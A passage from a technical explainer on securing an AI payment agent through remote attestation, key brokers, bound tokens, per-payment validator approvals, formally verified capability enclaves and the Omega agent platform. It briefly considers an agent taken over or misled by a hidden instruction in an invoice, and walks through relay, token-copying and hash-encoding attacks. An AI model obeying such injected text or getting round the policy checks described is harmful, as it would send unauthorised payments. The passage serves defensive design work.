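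The broker can send an existing signing key, a shared secret, or a certificate with its signing key. To avoid sending a long-lived secret, it can instead issue a new certificate for a signing key that the agent generated, or a short-lived bearer token encrypted for the agent. Novak and colleagues posted three revisions of the draft between 29 June and 21 July 2026, and its history lists no adoption by an IETF working group.

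Companies also use key brokers to protect model weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's blog post, gives the example of a developer who licenses a model to a customer but doesn't want the customer to copy it. The developer gives the customer the encrypted weights and the broker the key. The broker releases the key to the customer's server only if the server runs the approved program with the approved start-up options. The server decrypts the weights only in protected memory.

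The company behind the post had a problem with Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many machines. The launch measurement covered a whole machine but not the programs that Kubernetes started on it later. If the payment agent shared a machine with a program that formats newsletters, both would have the same attestation, and a broker that checked only the launch measurement would give the payment secret to either one. The attestation report therefore needs additional data that identifies the program. Confidential AI's design assumes that Kubernetes' control software may be hostile, so it couldn't take this data from that software.

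The broker can't take back a secret it has released. An attacker who later takes over the agent can copy the secret and use it from anywhere. Restarting the server doesn't help, because the secret works until the bank replaces it. If several agents share the secret, replacing it interrupts all of them. A good log at least shows how far the secret has spread. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the broker to record each release or refusal with the key, the request and the version of the policy.

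An update is fairly easy to manage. Release 5 can't get the secret until someone adds its measurement, 91, to the broker's policy, but the bank doesn't have to change anything. The company can accept both releases' measurements during the changeover and then remove release 4's, which is 85. Removing it stops new copies of release 4 from getting the secret, but copies already running keep it.

### A key that the agent generates itself

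In the second arrangement, the agent generates its own signing key, and the bank issues a token that works only with that key, so nobody sends the agent a secret.

1. The agent generates a key pair in its TEE, with private key sk and public key pk, and sends pk to the bank.
2. The bank sends a nonce n.
3. The hardware signs the report (85, n, H(pk)), which the agent sends to the bank.
4. The verifier appraises the report, and the bank checks that H(pk) is the hash of the key it received.
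5. The bank issues a token: "the holder of the private key for pk may pay A and B up to 500 euros each until Friday".
6. For each order, the bank sends a new nonce. The agent signs it together with the order, and the bank checks the signature and the limits.

A copied token is useless without sk. But the report shows only that a program with measurement 85 supplied H(pk), not where the key came from. A program that read its key from the cloud provider's disk could produce the same kind of report, and the provider would then have the key too. So before relying on premise 3, that only the measured workload can use the permission, someone has to examine release 4 and confirm that it generates the key itself and never exports it.

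The hash also protects against relaying. Suppose a thief uses a laptop to ask the bank for a token. The bank sends a nonce, and the thief forwards it to a genuine copy of the agent, gets a signed report and passes it to the bank. If the report contained only 85 and the nonce, the bank would accept it as fresh and issue a token to the laptop. With H(pk) in the report, the laptop's public key fails the check because its hash doesn't match. The thief could send the agent's public key instead, but then only the agent could use the token.

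The hash doesn't stop a thief who rents a suitable server and runs a real copy of the agent there, so the bank still has to check whose agent it is. For example, the company could sign pk with a key it keeps in its own office. Mihalcea (2026) argues more generally in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that attestation should complement ordinary authentication rather than replace it.

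That draft is about attested secure channels, which tie a report to one encrypted connection. Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which shows who is at the other end but not what software they run. In an attested channel, the signed report also contains a value derived from the connection, so a report relayed from a different connection fails. Mihalcea cites the 2026 vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 as an example of the severe flaws that attackers can exploit without this link. The draft also calls for a link to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, to stop an attacker from diverting a connection to a different machine.

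The draft is an informational document from June 2026 that expires in December. It sets goals for the IETF's SEAT working group, which is supposed to design the protocol, so it doesn't yet give the bank something to install.

In this second arrangement, an attacker who takes over the agent at noon can still sign orders until the token expires on Friday. If the attacker can copy sk from the TEE's memory, they can continue from a laptop even after the company restarts the server. If the company instead kept sk in a separate security chip that signs on request but never reveals the key, the attacker could sign orders only while in control of the agent.

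After an update, release 5 generates a new key and needs a new token. If the key exists only in memory, this happens at every restart. The bank must therefore count payments per company account, not per token. Otherwise an agent that restarted every hour would get a new allowance of 500 euros per supplier each time.

### A measurement condition in the token

So far the bank has checked the measurement once, when the agent got its permission. It can also check the measurement with every order if the token contains a condition such as "valid only with an attestation result less than 60 seconds old, showing measurement 85 and the key that signed this order".

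1. On Monday, the company adds this condition to the token and gives the token to the agent.
2. On Wednesday, the agent wants to pay supplier B. It gets a nonce from the verifier, and the hardware signs a report with 85, the nonce and H(pk).
3. The verifier signs a result that contains 85, H(pk) and the time, 10:00:05.
4. The agent signs the order with sk and sends it to the bank with the token and the result.
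5. The bank checks the token's limits, the result's signature and age, and the measurement. It also checks that the key in the result made the signature on the order.

A macaroon can express this as a restriction that requires a discharge from the verifier. Without the last check in step 5, which is easy to forget, a thief who copied the token could get a result from any genuine copy of the agent and present the two together.

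The measurement is usually taken at launch, so the time limit doesn't expose a later takeover. The limit helps once the company restarts the server. The restarted agent has a different key, and the attacker can't get new results for the old one, so a copied sk stops working within 60 seconds. In the second arrangement, it would have worked until Friday.

This arrangement handles updates worst. Every token that names measurement 85 stops working with release 5, and because nobody can remove a restriction from a macaroon, the company has to issue new tokens. It could avoid this by writing "an approved release of the payment agent" instead of 85 and letting the verifier decide which measurements qualify, but whoever controls the verifier's list could then approve a bad program for all the tokens at once.

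### Workload identities that carry evidence

Several drafts start with a workload's identity and add attestation to it. Most come from people working with WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identity of workloads that span several systems. The group's own draft, *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), defines the Workload Identity Token, a signed credential that ties a key to a workload's identity.

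The identity is often a SPIFFE ID, a name defined by an open standard for naming workloads. It consists of a trust domain, such as the company's internet domain, and a path, such as "ns/default/sa/payment-agent". The name can stay the same when the measurement changes from 85 to 91, so the bank can write its rules for the payment agent once, and the service that issues the tokens can determine which measurements qualify for that name.

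The abbreviations in the path stand for "namespace" and "service account", which are Kubernetes labels. In an ordinary Kubernetes system, a key broker relies on the control software to give each program the right label. If an attacker controls that software, the newsletter program could get the payment agent's name. The reliability of a SPIFFE ID therefore depends on the service that assigns it and the evidence that service checks.

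Liu, Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)*, propose putting the measurements in the identity token. The bank can then do a quick check by comparing them with its own list, or a deeper check by following a link to the full evidence and verifying the hardware's signature. Liu and colleagues recommend the deeper check for valuable operations such as financial transactions.

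With the quick check, the bank relies entirely on the token's issuer because it never sees the hardware's signature. The deeper check also has a gap. The agent proves with each request that it holds a private key, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they define no cryptographic link between this key and the measurements. If a careless issuer accepted a relayed report from a thief and put the thief's public key in the token, the full evidence could still appear valid. The bank would need H(pk) in the hardware's report to detect the mismatch.

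The proof of possession covers the type of request, the address it goes to and a hash of the identity token. It doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment order would normally state the account and the amount. TLS protects the body in transit, but not from a system that decrypts it before it reaches the bank.

The payment service may sit behind a proxy that ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the service. Such proxies are common, and *WIMSE Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026) includes them in its terminology. The proxy could use a report tied to the agent's connection to check who it was connected to, but the payment service would have to trust the proxy. Sending the evidence with the message can avoid this problem. The draft uses an identity token to establish who the caller is and separate evidence to assess whether the caller can be trusted. The workload's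 TEE generates this evidence, which is signed with an attestation key.

Both are individual drafts. The draft by Liu and colleagues expired on 26 September 2026. It defined the measurement format only for Intel TDX and left AMD's for later. The draft by Reddy and Ritz expires in December. A bank that used either one today would be building on a specification that may change or disappear.

### An approval for each payment

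Das uses a timeline of seven moments to show why an accurate attestation result doesn't settle whether a later payment is allowed. For the payment agent, it could look like this:

| Moment | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 8:00 | The hardware signs a report with measurement 85 |
| T1 | 8:01 | The bank accepts the attestation result |
| T2 | 9:30 | The agent reads two invoices from supplier A |
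| T3 | 9:31 | The agent proposes to pay A 100 euros |
| T4 | 9:40 | The company ends its contract with A and disputes the second invoice |
| T5 | 9:45 | The agent proposes to pay A 400 euros |
| T6 | 9:46 | The second order reaches the bank's payment system |

At T6 the agent is still running the approved program, and a token from Monday still allows a payment of 400 euros to A. A new attestation at 9:45 would show 85 again. To stop the payment, something has to compare this order with the company's policy after T4.

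In Das's design, a validator makes this comparison and a gateway makes sure that nobody can skip it. The validator's approval is a signed message called an execution handle. Suppose the agent wants to pay supplier B 400 euros, which the company still allows:

1. The agent sends the proposed order to the validator.
2. The validator looks up the agent's attestation result, which it may have stored since the morning, and checks the order against the current policy.
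3. If it approves, it hashes the exact order and signs a handle. The handle contains this hash, the agent's identity, a hash that identifies the attestation result, the gateway's name, an expiry time, a nonce and a transaction number.
4. The agent sends the order and the handle to the gateway.
5. The gateway computes the hash again from the order it received and compares it with the hash in the handle.
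6. If everything matches, it marks the nonce as used and releases the payment in one indivisible step.

In step 5, the gateway must not accept a hash from the agent, because the agent could send the hash of the approved order with a different order. The gateway also checks that a handle is present, that its signature is valid, and that its version and algorithm are accepted. The handle must name this gateway and this transaction, must not have expired, and must have an unused nonce. The general design also includes a reference to the policy that the validator applied, but Das omits it from the small version he specifies for testing.

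A copied handle is of little use to a thief because it works only once, for a payment the validator has already approved. In the test version, a thief could still use it, because none of the eight checks confirms that the sender is the agent named in the handle. The thief could send B's 400 euros a little early, and the gateway would then reject the agent's own order as a repeat. Das recommends adding proof of possession where possible.

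Das (2026, September revision) has implemented this design and reports in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for GPU, AI Accelerator, DPU, SmartNIC, and Confidential-Computing Infrastructure* that the code passes eleven automated tests. In the cases he specifies, the gateway must reject an order if someone has changed the amount from 100 to 100,000, changed the destination or sent the same handle twice. Creating a handle took about 50 microseconds and checking one took about 140, which is negligible next to a language model's response time.

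Das ran these tests himself on a narrow example. The "payment" is an entry in a local database, and the attestation tokens use an experimental format. The tests show that the steps work together, but not that the design withstands an attack on a real payment system. Das discloses in the draft that he has patent applications pending on the broader design.

A handle with a correct hash can still rely on out-of-date data when the gateway uses it. Suppose the agent requests approval for two payments of 300 euros to B. When the validator checks each request, the bank's ledger shows that B has received nothing, so it approves both. The gateway finds two valid handles with different nonces and pays 600 euros. Das suggests including in each handle the version of the data used for the decision. If both handles contain "ledger version 17", the first payment changes the ledger to version 18 and the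 second handle stops working. Alternatively, the gateway can check the total again when it pays.

Lost messages cause a similar problem. If the gateway pays B but the confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may request a new approval and pay twice. The gateway should store the transaction number so that it can answer a repeated order with the earlier confirmation instead of paying again.

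The validator's location matters most after an attacker takes control of the agent. If the validator runs outside the agent's TEE, the attacker can only propose orders, and the validator approves only those the policy allows. If it runs in the same TEE, the attacker may be able to reach its signing key and approve any order. Das allows either location, but a company that wants protection against bugs in the agent should run the validator outside the agent's TEE.

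The design doesn't need a new kind of token, since Das accepts that a very narrow OAuth token could do the same job if the bank compared it with the exact order. He also acknowledges that other drafts already describe signed approvals tied to a hash of the request. He adds the requirement that the payment must be impossible without the check.

### One approval, two payments

A hash identifies a string of characters rather than the payment the bank cares about, so approval of one payment can cover another if both produce the same string.

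Suppose supplier A's account number is 71, and an attacker has account 7. The validator forms the string by writing the account number and then the amount, with nothing between them. It approves 500 euros to A and signs the hash of "71500". The attacker, who controls the agent, now sends an order for 1,500 euros to account 7. The gateway forms the string in the same way and again gets "71500":

H("71" || "500") = H("71500") = H("7" || "1500").

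The attacker receives three times the approved amount with a matching hash and a valid signature because the encoding doesn't record where one field ends and the next begins. The fields "71" and "500" are encoded as "71500", and so are "7" and "1500", so the attack works without breaking the hash function. Including the length of each field fixes this, since "2:71,3:500" and "1:7,4:1500" are different strings.

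One example in Das joins the command to delete a server and the server's name in this way. A collision is unlikely to help an attacker with those strings, but copying the formula for payments would be a mistake. His test version uses a standard encoding that records the type and length of each field. It still joins two values directly when it computes the hash that identifies the attestation result, but an attacker would find that harder to exploit because both values come from the trusted verifier's side.

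A second kind of ambiguity arises when two programs read the same string differently. Suppose an order contains the field "amount" twice, first with 400 and then with 4,000. The validator's software uses the first value and approves the order, but the bank's software uses the last and pays 4,000 euros. The gateway's comparison can't catch this because the text of the order hasn't changed.

The gateway could reject any order with a repeated field, or write a new order from the values it checked and send only that to the bank. Das's test version allows only one exact layout for the order, which he says is suitable only for a demonstration. He leaves the rules for real systems to later specifications. He also suggests hashing the name of the encoding rules along with the order, so that nobody can read a string written under one set of rules as if it followed another.

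Encoding rules can also be too strict. If the agent lists the amount before the account and the validator uses the opposite order, the same payment gets a different hash and the gateway rejects it. Rejecting a valid payment is inconvenient but safe, and a payment system should prefer it to accepting an invalid one.

### The four arrangements compared

The table assumes that the bank or the gateway enforces the payment limits and that the arrangements include the protections described above.

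| | Someone copies the token or secret | Someone relays a report | Someone takes over the agent after the check | The company installs release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret from a key broker | Can use it from anywhere until the bank replaces it | Gets a secret that only the genuine machine can decrypt | Can copy the secret and use it from anywhere | The broker must accept 91, and the bank changes nothing |
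| Key in the report | Gains nothing without the private key | Gets a token that only the genuine machine can use | Can pay within the limits until the token expires, even from elsewhere if they can copy the key | The agent needs a new key and a new token |
| Measurement condition in the token | Gains nothing without the private key and a fresh result | Gains nothing, because the result names a different key | Can pay within the limits until shortly after a restart | Tokens that name 85 stop working |
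| Approval for each payment | Can trigger one approved payment, once | Gains nothing if the validator links the report to the agent's key | Can make only payments that the validator approves | The validator must accept 91, and a new order format can cause refusals |

The last arrangement best limits the damage from a takeover, but the validator needs to check each payment against business records that the token doesn't include, such as contracts, purchase orders or earlier payments. A validator that only checks the rule "A or B, up to 500 euros" adds little if the bank already enforces that rule.

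The company could use a key in the report for all operations, with tokens that last an hour, and require a separate approval only for payments. Mihalcea describes an alternative in which an agent must present fresh evidence over its existing connection before an operation such as a payment. This evidence should reflect the agent's current settings and permissions as well as the program it loaded.

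### When the bank sees only an ordinary credential

Measurement conditions and separate approvals require changes to the service, in this case the bank, and many services won't make them. Novak and colleagues mention programs from outside suppliers, software that needs a long official review before any change, and departments with different priorities. Their extreme case is an ancient COBOL program that communicates through a virtual paper tape. For such services, the broker checks the attestation and gives the agent a password, key or certificate of a type the service already accepts.

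This makes attestation much easier to introduce, because the company can move the agent into a TEE without asking the bank for anything. However, the bank can't distinguish the attested agent from anyone else who has the same credential. If an administrator saved a copy of the payment secret last year, that copy still works, even though the company now releases the secret only after attestation. The company therefore has to replace the secret when it introduces the broker and close every other way of getting the new one, and the bank can't confirm that it has done either.

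The bank also can't apply its own standards. It might want to require current firmware for payments above 10,000 euros, but it can't see the firmware version. If researchers break the security of the agent's processor type, the broker can stop issuing credentials within a minute, but the bank will keep accepting existing ones until they expire or someone revokes them. Short lifetimes help here, as they do with any stolen token.

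Some facts behind a credential can change without an attack. Novak and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that moves a running workload from Germany to France. A credential with the claim "Country=Germany" becomes false, while one with "Region=Europe" remains true. A service that checks the evidence itself might detect the move, but one that receives only the credential will not.

Sharing a credential among many copies of an agent removes more detail. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) discusses workloads that run the same code with the same security settings, so that the services they use can't tell them apart. Sharing is convenient when a company has to start hundreds of copies quickly. Novak and Birkholz call sharing one private key among copies "unorthodox", but point out that hundreds of sudden requests for new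 credentials could look like an attack to an outside issuer.

If a hundred payment agents sign their orders with the same key and an attacker takes over one of them, the bank can't block that agent without blocking the other ninety-nine. If each agent had its own key, the bank could block only the compromised one, and the company could keep paying its suppliers while it investigated.

The broker becomes the most valuable target for an attacker. Anyone who can add a measurement to its policy can get a working credential for any program, and the bank will treat that program as an ordinary customer. So when the service receiving the credential can't check attestation, premise 3 depends on the broker, the people allowed to edit its policy, and whether the company has found every old copy of the secret.

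## What has been proved about capabilities and attestation together

So far, the case for each arrangement has rested on why particular attacks fail, such as copying a token or relaying a report, but there may be attacks nobody has considered. A mathematical proof can cover every program an attacker might run, as long as the real system matches the proof's assumptions. In *Cerisier*, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first program logic for reasoning about trusted, untrusted and attested code together. A program logic is a set of rules for proving what a program can and can't do. Theirs applies to a model of a processor with built-in capabilities, and they checked all the proofs with Rocq, a proof-checking program.

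### Capabilities in the processor

On an ordinary processor, a memory address is just a number, and a program can calculate any number it likes. CHERI, a family of processor extensions, requires a capability for every access to memory. Georges, Guéneau and colleagues (2021), in *Cerise*, the work that Cerisier extends, model such a capability as

(p, b, e, a),

where p is the permission, such as read-only or read and write, b is the start of a memory region, e is its end, and a is the address the capability currently points to. The processor allows an access only if p permits it and b ≤ a < e. A program can move a freely, but it can derive a capability with permission p′ and region b′ to e′ only if

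p′ ≤ p, b ≤ b′ and e′ ≤ e,

where p′ ≤ p means that p′ allows nothing that p forbids.

Programs can't forge a capability by writing out its contents. On Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI chip, a capability has 128 bits plus one that records whether it is authentic. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) explains that the system starts with a root capability that has the maximum authority, and any other authentic capability must be derived from authentic ones.

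Suppose the payment agent's server stores an invoice at addresses 100 to 199 and the limit, 500, at address 200. A trusted program holds the capability (read and write, 100, 201, 100). Before it lets untrusted code process the invoice, it narrows the capability to (read and write, 100, 200, 100) and deletes its other capabilities from the registers, the processor's small working storage. The untrusted code can change the capability's address to 200, but the processor blocks the access because the address must be less than the upper bound, which is also 200. Georges and colleagues prove a similar result for a secret number stored directly after a short text. The number stays the same throughout the run, whatever code receives the text.

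The trusted program may need its private data again when untrusted code calls it later, so it can hand out a sentry capability, which lets the holder start a piece of code but not read or change it. When the holder starts the code, the processor restores the code's access to its own memory. Georges and colleagues use a sentry capability to build a counter that untrusted code can increase but not overwrite. The wrapper W could protect its running total the same way. The counter's code must clear a register before it returns, because the register still contains a capability to the counter. Without that instruction, the caller could set the counter to any value.

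### Seals and enclaves

A program can also seal a capability, so that nobody can use or change it until a program with the right authority unseals it. Each seal has a number. If the program that checks payment limits keeps the authority to seal with number 7 and gives everyone the authority to unseal it, the seal works as a signature, because anyone who opens the value knows that the limit checker sealed it. If the program instead keeps the authority to unseal and gives everyone the authority to seal, the seal works as encryption. The processor enforces these rules without any cryptographic calculation, so sealing takes a single instruction.

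The bank's software still has to verify which program owns seal 7 and that nobody else can change that program. If untrusted code loaded the limit checker into memory, it might have kept a capability to that memory and could later change 500 to 50,000.

*CHERI-TrEE* (Van Strydonck, Noorman and colleagues, 2023) adds enclaves, or isolated components, to a capability processor. When a program asks to become an enclave, the processor searches all registers and memory for other capabilities to the program's memory region and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise, it hashes the program's code, assigns new seal numbers and records them with the hash in a table. Other software on the machine can then give the processor a seal number and get the hash of the program that owns it. This is local attestation, which needs no signed report because both programs use the same processor.

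The search is slow on large machines. It took about 1.1 milliseconds per megabyte on a simulated Morello chip, so a server with 16 gigabytes of memory would need roughly 18 seconds per search. Van Strydonck and colleagues designed the system for small embedded devices and suggest faster methods for larger ones. Their security argument is informal and assumes that the enclave is written correctly and never leaks its private data. They left a formal proof for future work.

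### A specification for unknown code

To prove something about a program, one usually needs its code. Georges and colleagues instead prove a statement about all code at once. They ask which values a trusted program can give to unknown code without risking an invariant, a fact that must stay true, such as "address 200 contains 500". They call such values safe to share:

- An integer is always safe.
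- A capability to read and write memory is safe if everything in that memory is safe and must remain so.
- A sentry capability is safe if its code can run safely however often untrusted code calls it, and whatever safe values it receives.
- A sealed capability, an addition in Cerisier, is safe if its contents satisfy the predicate for that seal. A predicate is a condition on a value, such as "equals 42".

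Capability safety means that code can never gain more authority than its initial capabilities gave it. The universal contract expresses this as a specification for arbitrary code. If every register contains a value that is safe to share, the machine can run any code without breaking an invariant. The proof considers each instruction in turn. Given only safe values, an instruction either produces only safe values or starts trusted code, which needs its own proof. Untrusted code therefore can't break an invariant, however it combines instructions.

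The contract allows the machine to stop with an error. If untrusted code tries to read address 200, the processor halts and the limit stays at 500. Allowing this is sensible for security, but it means the contract doesn't guarantee that any supplier will get paid.

Attestation adds a difficulty because an enclave's code may begin as part of the untrusted software. Rousseau and colleagues therefore register the enclaves of interest before they apply the contract. For each, they list its identity I (a hash of its code and start address) and a predicate P for the values it signs. They must then prove that the enclave signs only values that satisfy P and never leaks its signing key. With that proof, the extended contract guarantees that if arbitrary untrusted code supplies a sealed value and the processor's table links the seal to I, the value satisfies P.

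### How the client knows that the result is 42

In the main example, a client wants the result of a calculation but can only get it through an untrusted intermediary. For simplicity, the correct result is always 42.

1. The client calls the intermediary, which can run any code it likes.
2. If the intermediary cooperates, it loads the calculation program and asks the processor to make it an enclave. The processor checks that nobody else has access to the program's memory, and then records its identity and gives it a signing key.
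3. The enclave calculates 42, seals it and returns it to the intermediary with the authority to unseal it.
4. The intermediary passes both to the client.
5. The client asks the processor which program owns the seal. If the identity is not the one it expects, the client stops.
6. The client unseals the value and asserts that it is 42.

The proof must show that the assertion in step 6 never fails, even if the intermediary does something else in steps 2 to 4.

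| What the proof establishes | The fact it uses |
|---|---|
| The enclave signs only 42 | Its code is known, and nobody else has its memory or signing key |
| The intermediary can't break an invariant | The universal contract, whose condition about the enclave the previous row satisfies |
| The sealed value satisfies its seal's predicate | The value came from untrusted code, which can supply only safe values |
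| That predicate is "equals 42" | The processor returned the expected identity, which has this predicate registered |
| The client's assertion never fails on the modelled machine | A final theorem that turns results in the logic into facts about the machine's behaviour |

The intermediary could invent the number 43, but it couldn't seal that number with the enclave's key. If it used another program's key, the client would see the wrong identity and stop. It could also load a changed version of the calculation program, but that version would have a different hash. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the intermediary will return the result.

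### Two enclaves that check each other

Some tasks need two enclaves, A and B, that each verify the other. Their code can't simply contain each other's hashes, because each hash would then depend on the other. Rousseau and colleagues verify a model of an existing solution called MAGE, which hashes each enclave's code separately from a table that lists both code hashes. A combines B's code hash from the table with the hash of the table to get B's full identity.

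In their example, A signs 42. B checks A's identity, which establishes that the value must be 42, and then signs 43. A then checks B in the same way. The proof that each enclave behaves correctly relies on the other doing so, so Rousseau and colleagues use a form of induction over the steps of execution to avoid circular reasoning. The scheme also assumes that hashing the code and table together gives the same result as combining their separate hashes. Standard hash functions don't have this property, so a real processor would have to hash the two parts separately.

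In a third example, a reader enclave checks that it has the only capability to a sensor and sets the sensor's value to 21. A second enclave verifies the reader, gets the value and doubles it, and the main program asserts that the result is 42. Each enclave here signs a sentry capability, so the predicate describes what happens when somebody calls the code. The payment agent would need something similar for its Friday deadline, because the limit checker has to get the time from a clock that the untrusted code can't change. However, the sensor in the proof is only a memory location, since the model doesn't include input or output devices.

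### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes premise 1, that the hardware's reports are true. It describes a processor that follows its specification exactly, and Van Strydonck and colleagues' attacker model excludes side channels and attacks on the hardware. The base model that Cerisier extends is also much simpler than a real server. It has no virtual memory or privilege levels, and it can store integers of any size.

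Rousseau and colleagues assume that different programs never have the same hash. Real hash functions produce fixed-length outputs, so collisions must exist, even if nobody can feasibly find one. They also use seals to model perfect signatures. These simplifications are common, but because of them the proof doesn't establish the strength of any particular hash function or signature scheme.

The theorem also assumes that the untrusted code's memory initially contains only integers and capabilities to that same memory. It wouldn't apply if the start-up software accidentally left a capability to the client's memory there. It requires the exact code of the client and the registered enclaves, with a proof for each. The enclave that returns 42 has only 20 instructions, whereas a real limit checker would have to parse orders and handle dates. Much of the roughly 35,000-line development can be reused,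 though, because the universal contract needs to be proved only once for a given machine.

The proof covers local attestation on a single machine. It doesn't cover remote attestation or input and output, and it doesn't prove that data stays secret. Rousseau and colleagues believe their method could extend to these areas and to other attestation systems. That seems plausible, but remote attestation would require a model of cryptography, which Cerisier doesn't have.

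A verified system can still have flaws if the verification left something out or contained a mistake. Rousseau and colleagues mention that other researchers later found several errors in the verification approach of VRASED, an earlier attestation system. Rocq makes mistakes in the logic much less likely, but it can't check whether a real chip behaves like the model.

### Treating the language model as untrusted code

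Rousseau and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their theorem to the payment agent is an inference. The language model and any scripts it writes would be the arbitrary untrusted code, a small limit checker would be the verified enclave, and the bank's gateway would be the client. This assumes, for now, that they all run on one capability machine.

The limit checker would sign only orders that satisfy a predicate such as "the payee is A or B, and the total signed for this payee is at most 500 euros". If the proof succeeded, every order the gateway accepted would satisfy this predicate. This would hold even if an invoice contained a hidden instruction, someone replaced the model's weights, or the agent wrote a malicious script. The company wouldn't need a reference value for code that the agent writes during the run, because the universal contract covers all code.

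The model could even run on another company's server. Its answers would arrive as text, which the machine stores as integers, and integers are always safe to share. A GPU in the same server would need more care because, if it could write directly to main memory, it might bypass the checks CHERI applies to the processor's own instructions.

The predicate doesn't stop untrusted code from presenting the same sealed order twice, so each order needs a serial number and the gateway must reject repeats, as Das's gateway does. Since the gateway's code is known, a proof could cover this check too.

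Untrusted code might also start two copies of the limit checker, each with a total of zero. In Van Strydonck and colleagues' design, both copies have the same identity because the hash excludes the program's location in memory. Together they could sign orders for 1,000 euros to A. The gateway could prevent this by accepting only one copy's seal or by keeping the total itself. Rousseau and colleagues include the start address in the identity, so in their model the gateway could require a copy at a particular address.

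In this setup, the theorem would support premise 2, because the measurement covers the limit checker, and premise 3, because untrusted code can't get the signing key or widen the limit. It would support premise 4 only for orders that pass through the verified gateway. An email to the finance clerk could bypass the gateway without contradicting the theorem. If the bank were on another computer, as it normally would be, someone would have to justify the remote attestation and the network connection separately.

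### Payments that are permitted but wrong

The theorem doesn't help against the forged 400-euro invoice in A's name. The resulting order satisfies the predicate, so the limit checker signs it and the gateway's assertion succeeds.

The example with 42 doesn't have this problem because the predicate is exactly the condition the client wants met. For payments, the company wants to pay only what it owes, which depends on events outside the computer, such as whether a delivery arrived. The predicate could also require a matching purchase order, but a proof can't establish that the purchase records are true.

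The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent leaking a confidential figure in a payment's description. The definition treats all integers as safe to share because it protects invariants, not secrets. Georges and colleagues needed a separate model to prove that unknown code can't read a secret. Even with such a proof, the company would have to decide which figures are secret and which the agent needs for its work.

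## Agent platforms that enforce permissions inside attested environments

Even a fully verified limit checker protects only the orders that reach it. Premise 4 therefore requires complete mediation, which means that every access to a protected resource passes a check. For an agent, this comes down to three conditions:

- The agent can affect the outside world only through the platform it runs on.
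- The platform checks every action it carries out for the agent.
- The outside service accepts no orders that have skipped the platform.

### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Omega, a research system from the Technical University of Munich and the Portuguese institute INESC-ID, goes furthest towards meeting these conditions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega's design for cloud servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 GPU.

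Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine slows startup and limits how many agents a host can run. On the researchers' server, a protected machine took about 18 seconds to boot, compared with about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 protected machines per host. A company that started a new agent for every invoice would wait about 18 seconds before each job, which might need only a few calls to the model. A protected machine also shields the agent from the cloud provider but doesn't restrict what the agent can send or to whom.

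Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels, which AMD's processors enforce. The processor keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory, and software at a lower level can't change the permissions set by a higher one.

| Privilege level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures the software that loads after it and sets the lower levels' access to memory |
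| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Controls the network, storage and GPU, starts agents and checks their requests |
| 2 (lowest) | Agents and the language model service | Reads invoices and proposes actions |

Each agent has its own area of memory, which other agents can't read. It has no direct access to the network or the disk, so it has to go through the software at level 1 to get an answer from the model, call an outside tool, send a message to another agent, or save and retrieve notes.

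The language model runs as a separate service on the confidential GPU. The platform checks the GPU's attestation report and then encrypts all data passing between the processor and the GPU. Agents can send prompts and receive answers, but they can't read the model's weights. The platform also encrypts the agents' saved notes and numbers them with a counter that can't go backwards, so the cloud provider can't restore an old copy.

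### One payment order in Omega

Suppose the payment agent wants to send supplier B 400 euros:

1. The agent asks the orchestrator to call the bank's transfer function with the payee B and the amount 400.
2. A policy engine in the orchestrator reads the destination, the function and these values, and compares them with the policy.
3. If the policy allows the call, the platform sends it to the bank. Otherwise the agent gets an error message.
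4. The orchestrator records the request and the decision in a tamper-evident log, in which nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. The user gets the relevant part of the log with the result.

The policy engine runs outside the agent's memory, so an agent misled by a malicious invoice can't edit the policy or skip the check. In Omega, the agent requests a function by name, and the orchestrator looks up whether that agent may call it, as with an access control list, instead of checking a capability token.

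A policy is a set of logical conditions. The payment agent's policy could require that the destination is the bank, the function is "transfer", the payee is A or B, and the amount is at most 500 euros. A policy can also limit how often an agent calls a function, or require a person to confirm each call. Omega translates the policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine.

The policy language can compare each amount with a limit and count calls, but its published conditions don't include a running total of earlier amounts. With a limit of two transfers of 500 euros each, the agent could send 1,000 euros to A, so the bank would still have to keep the total. A typing error could also remove a limit without anyone noticing, whereas a misspelled restriction in a macaroon fails more safely. If the company's policy limited calls to "tranfer", the count would presumably stay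 at zero and the agent could call "transfer" without limit.

### Measuring the platform once

The company also needs evidence that the rented machine really runs Omega with this policy. Attesting everything for each task would be slow. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, it took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, or 25.5 seconds in total. Most of these parts stay the same from one task to the next, so Omega measures them once and later adds only what has changed. This is differential attestation:

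1. **Start-up.** The hardware measures the trusted monitor. The monitor measures the firmware and the platform as they load, and stops the start-up if a measurement differs from its reference value. The platform then checks the GPU's report.
2. **First contact.** The user sends a nonce. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key that the platform has just generated. The user checks the report and uses the key to set up encryption for later requests.
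3. **First run of an agent.** Omega fetches the agent's components from a registry, measures each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
4. **Every task.** Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these hashes with the stored ones.

After the first run, attestation adds only about 0.2 seconds to each task. The final report covers:

- the agent's program and the policy that its provider wrote;
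- the language model, with any adapters and other data;
- the user's input and the user's policy;
- the result;
- the user's nonce.

For the payment agent, this deals with much of premise 2, because the measurements include both the policy that contains the number 500 and the software that applies it.

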